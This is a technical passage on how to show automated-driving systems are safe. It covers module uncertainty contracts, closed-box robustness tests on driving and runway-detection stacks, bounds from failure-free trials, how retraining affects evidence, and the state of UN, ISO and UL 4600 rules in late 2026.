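Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, show how a limit on a whole system becomes a requirement on one module's uncertainty. They start from

$$P(C(u) > c) < \alpha$$

where $u$ is the control output, $C(u)$ is a cost such as passing too close to somebody, and the designer chooses the thresholds $c$ and $\alpha$. Each module has a contract, which consists of assumptions about its input and guarantees about its output. One module's guarantees have to cover the next module's assumptions. If engineers know the contract for the whole car and the one for the planner, they can work out what the forecaster must guarantee.

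The law of total probability does the work. Let $z$ be the type of scene, and let $l$ describe the forecaster's output by combining its stated uncertainty with its actual error. The chance of a high cost is the sum over all cases, each weighted by how often it occurs:

$$\sum_z \sum_l P(C(u) > c \mid l, z)\; P(l \mid z)\; P(z) < \alpha$$

$P(z)$ comes from representative driving data. Engineers measure the first factor, which describes the planner, by feeding the planner each kind of forecaster output and recording its plans. The inequality then limits the middle factor, which describes the forecaster.

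For example, set $\alpha$ at 0.5 percent, and let pedestrians be close to the car in 10 percent of scenes. In those scenes, the planner exceeds the cost threshold 40 percent of the time when the forecast is confidently wrong and 1 percent of the time otherwise. In all other scenes, it exceeds the threshold 0.1 percent of the time. If $q$ is the share of close scenes with a confidently wrong forecast, the condition is

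$$0.1\,\big(0.40\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)\big) + 0.9 \times 0.001 < 0.005$$

so $q$ must stay below 7.9 percent. A planner that kept more room by default, and exceeded the threshold in only 10 percent of the confidently wrong cases, would relax the requirement to 34 percent. In a city where pedestrians are close in 20 percent of scenes, the original planner would need a $q$ below 2.8 percent. The same forecaster could therefore be good enough for one city and not for another.

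Deglurkar and colleagues tried this on a research driving stack that combines the Trajectron++ forecaster with a planner and a controller, using 12,452 data points from nuScenes. As the forecaster's uncertainty rises, an "agent-avoiding" planner keeps further from the nearest road user, while a "lane-keeping" planner is meant to rely less on the forecast and stay in the middle of its lane. They held each forecast fixed and set the uncertainty by hand to values between 0 and 1. They scored the plans with a safety cost, which depends on the closest distance to any other road user, and a holistic cost, which also covers progress, lane position and control effort.

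With the agent-avoiding planner, higher uncertainty made the plans safer but raised their holistic cost. The forecaster could therefore output high uncertainty often under a limit on the safety cost, but not under a limit on the holistic cost. The lane-keeping planner mostly did best on both costs at an uncertainty of about 0.5, largely because its formula weights collisions, relative to lane position, in proportion to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty. This weight peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the planner would give collisions no weight if the forecast were completely certain. The method revealed this flaw in the planner without anyone driving the car.

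Their other system looks for vehicles on the runway in images from a camera on a Boeing aircraft, to help pilots decide whether to land. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and a tracker turns the scores into a probability that the object exists. Here $l$ is the calibration error of the scores. The researchers compared three trackers on 12 landing scenarios. The "naive" tracker uses each score as it is, while the "regression" and "histogram" trackers use the mean and variance of recent scores. As the detector's calibration got worse, the naive tracker's estimates deteriorated fastest, so an engineer who chose it would need a better-calibrated detector.

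This kind of analysis needs an interface where engineers can read the uncertainty, compare it with the truth and replace it. An end-to-end policy has such an interface only if its planner depends on a readable output.

### How much disturbance a system can absorb

The same paper proposes a robustness measure that treats the system as a closed box, so developers could apply it to either architecture. Let $p_\epsilon(x)$ be the input $x$ after a disturbance of size $\epsilon$, and $f$ the whole system. The measure is the size of the set

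$$S = \{\epsilon : \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(f(p_\epsilon(x)))\,] < c\}$$

as a share of the disturbances considered. One evaluation of the driving system takes about 15 minutes, so Deglurkar and colleagues tested 35 disturbances and fitted a Gaussian process, a surface with error bars, to the results. They counted a disturbance as tolerable only if the fit gave at least 90 percent confidence that the average cost stayed below the limit.

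For the driving system, they altered the most recent acceleration and steering rate of the nearest road user. The costs below are in hundredths, relative to the same stack with perfect knowledge of that road user's future. Lower is better, and a negative cost means the stack did better than it did with perfect knowledge. The uncertainty came either from the spread of the most likely predicted path or from doubt about which behaviour would occur.

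| Planner (source of uncertainty) | Holistic cost | Tolerated | Safety cost | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 1.44 | 9% | 0.46 | 4% |
| Agent-avoiding (path spread) | −0.76 | 0% | 0.38 | 4% |
| Agent-avoiding (behaviour) | 2.90 | 8% | −2.63 | 7% |
| Lane-keeping (path spread) | −0.49 | 100% | 7.77 | 0% |
| Lane-keeping (behaviour) | −0.19 | 100% | 8.28 | 0% |

Deglurkar and colleagues report that, for each cost, some planner that uses uncertainty beats the baseline on both performance and robustness. No planner does so for both costs. A developer who submitted only the holistic results could present the lane-keeping planner as robust to every disturbance considered, although it drove closer to other road users and never met the safety limit. The safety differences are small. If the unit is metres, as in nuScenes, the lane-keeping planner passed about 8 cm closer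 on average than a planner with perfect knowledge, and the best agent-avoiding planner passed 2.6 cm further away.

For the runway system, the disturbance was a change in image brightness:

| Tracker | Miss rate | Tolerated | False-positive rate | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 0.217 | 93% | 0.048 | 80% |
| Naive | 0.286 | 22% | 0.032 | 0% |
| Regression | 0.227 | 77% | 0.075 | 56% |
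| Histogram | 0.204 | 82% | 0.079 | 17% |

The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer objects at normal brightness, but the tracker that ignored the detector's confidence tolerated the widest range of brightness on both measures. The three trackers that used confidence were more robust in locating objects accurately. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that brightness changes degrade the detections, and a tracker can do little about an object the detector has missed.

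An authority should be careful with the zeros in these tables. The naive tracker's false-positive rate at normal brightness was 0.032, far below the limit of 0.11, yet the method did not count even unaltered images as tolerable. With only 11 brightness levels tested, this result may reflect wide error bars more than a fragile tracker. Both analyses assume an open-loop system, so neither captures errors that compound as the car drives.

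### Adding guarantees together

If each of three modules fails in at most 0.1 percent of cases, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.3 percent:

$$P(F_1 \cup F_2 \cup F_3) \le P(F_1) + P(F_2) + P(F_3)$$

This bound holds even if the modules' failures are correlated, unlike the low failure rate calculated by multiplying a driver's rate by its checker's. But each module's 0.1 percent failure rate applies only to inputs that satisfy its assumptions. Suppose engineers tested the forecaster on positions with errors below 0.5 m, but the perception module is guaranteed only to keep errors below 1 m, and 5 percent of its errors fall between the two. If the forecaster could fail in all of these untested cases, the bound rises from 0.3 to 5.3 percent. Such gaps are probably common, because benchmarks for forecasters usually assume noise-free input.

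Failure rates also have to be extremely low. A stack that makes ten decisions a second and gets 0.3 percent of them wrong fails 108 times an hour. Most of those failures would be harmless, but if every one counted, Mobileye's target of ten million hours between failures would require each of three modules to fail less than about once in a trillion decisions.

Contracts cover only the failures someone thought to define. If a low damage score caused Waymo's crash with the utility pole, every module could have met its contract.

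### Counting trials without a failure

Developers can also test the complete car and count failures, whatever its architecture. If the car fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

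A thousand failure-free trials therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate. This matches the figure for the three modules but requires no assumptions about interfaces. Showing that each module has a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failure-free trials per module, and three separate 95 percent bounds guarantee only 85 percent confidence that all of them hold. However, testing modules on recorded data is much cheaper than running test drives.

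For rare failures, the count becomes very large. Showing that a system meets Mobileye's target would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about three and a half years with 1,000 cars driving nonstop. A single failure during that time raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the driving the car will do. A thousand passes through one junction, for example, are not independent trials of city driving. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but success there may not carry over to the real world, as Gervet and colleagues found with their end-to-end robot.

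Automated cars can reduce total harm while shifting risk from one group to another. Partly for this reason, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test. For example, if human drivers would have killed 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars kill 40 of each, total deaths fall by 20 percent but pedestrian deaths double.

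### What retraining does to the evidence

A record of failure-free hours applies only to the software that drove them. If a company retrained its end-to-end policy every month during those three and a half years, the 30 million hours would be divided among about 40 different networks. The newest network's month of driving would show only that it fails less than about once in 240,000 hours. The company could argue that the new network resembles the old one and test both on the same scenarios. But retraining can change any part of the network, so a fix for how the car responds to school buses might also change how it responds to cyclists.

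The whole-car count also restarts for a modular stack, but more of the other evidence still applies. If engineers retrain only the forecaster, the planner still responds to each kind of forecast as before, and the mix of scenes on the road stays the same. In the pedestrian example, they would only need to check that the new forecaster is confidently wrong in fewer than 7.9 percent of close scenes.

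This saving depends on $l$ capturing everything about the forecast that matters to the planner. For example, if the old forecaster's mistakes lasted a tenth of a second and the new one's last two seconds, the car could be much more dangerous even with the same share of wrong forecasts. Joint training removes most of the saving because the planner changes along with the forecaster.

Regulators do not distinguish between the two architectures in what they require before deployment. A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, treats retraining as creating a new system version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify, have reassessed and release under the UN rules for software updates. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the carmakers' association OICA supported the principle that such software needs approval before deployment.

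### Standards and approval rules in late 2026

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or sensors are inadequate, as in the crash with the white trailer. The standard replaced an earlier specification, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release (ISO, 2022).

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. An ISO draft included a chapter on choosing AI technologies and architectural measures, but the published document does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. A developer of an end-to-end policy therefore gets a framework for the safety argument but little guidance on making that argument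 for a network with billions of parameters.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, centres on the safety case and does not prescribe an architecture. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether the safety case still holds once the cars are on the road. Koopman and Wagner explain that one incident does not necessarily invalidate a safety case, because the case may already allow for some incidents. If it allows one per 100 million miles and the fleet has driven 10 million, the chance of at least one incident is 9.5 percent, but the chance of two or more is only 0.5 percent. A second incident would therefore be strong evidence that the safety case is wrong.

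The UN rules on automated driving systems are the most important new development. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two versions on 24 June 2026, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference between them. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws.

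Regulation No. 185, the binding version of the UN's rules for driverless vehicles, was still not in force in early December, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had said the rules would take effect in about a month. The UN notified governments of the draft after receiving it on 28 July, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). A UN official expects it to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). China has published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

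The UN rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft neither mandates a technology nor sets numerical performance limits. The manufacturer submits a safety case, undergoes audits of its safety management, and must show that its simulations are credible. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) adds that no single validation method is enough. A company therefore could not rely on either failure-free miles or module contracts alone.

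The rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service, report safety-relevant events and record data in standard formats, with help interpreting the data. Sidley's account of the draft includes no requirement that a system explain individual decisions. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have cars keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Those images could help an investigator see what the car faced but would not be enough to rerun an end-to-end policy.

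### Objections to the safety case

Koopman doubts that the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase central to these rules, is enough. In his slides, it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and he compares it to food that is free of poison but not necessarily edible. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) also asks whether the definition of a safety case breaks down when nobody can fully describe the operating environment, and one of his examples is a crash into an articulated bus.

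These criticisms apply to autonomous systems in general, and Cruise's car, which hit such a bus, had a modular stack. Machine learning adds a further difficulty. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), safety engineers including Koopman call it disruptive for their methods. Traditional safety engineering traces each requirement to a piece of the design that meets it, but in a trained network, examples replace much of that design. This problem affects only the learned modules of a modular stack, each of which has a fairly narrow task to test, whereas in an end-to-end policy it affects the whole of driving.

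GM's compound AI is partly a response to this, while Wayve wants to support a safety case without returning to hand-written interfaces. The suppliers' association CLEPA welcomes the UN framework as "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). CLEPA helped to draft the framework, and its members sell the technology.

Neutral rules leave much to the judgment of the people who assess each safety case. According to a proposal for a UN expert group on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. The group has since drafted a reference document, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group asked for another year and aims to submit a formal version in June 2027. The first approvals under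 Regulation No. 185 could become possible about five months before that.
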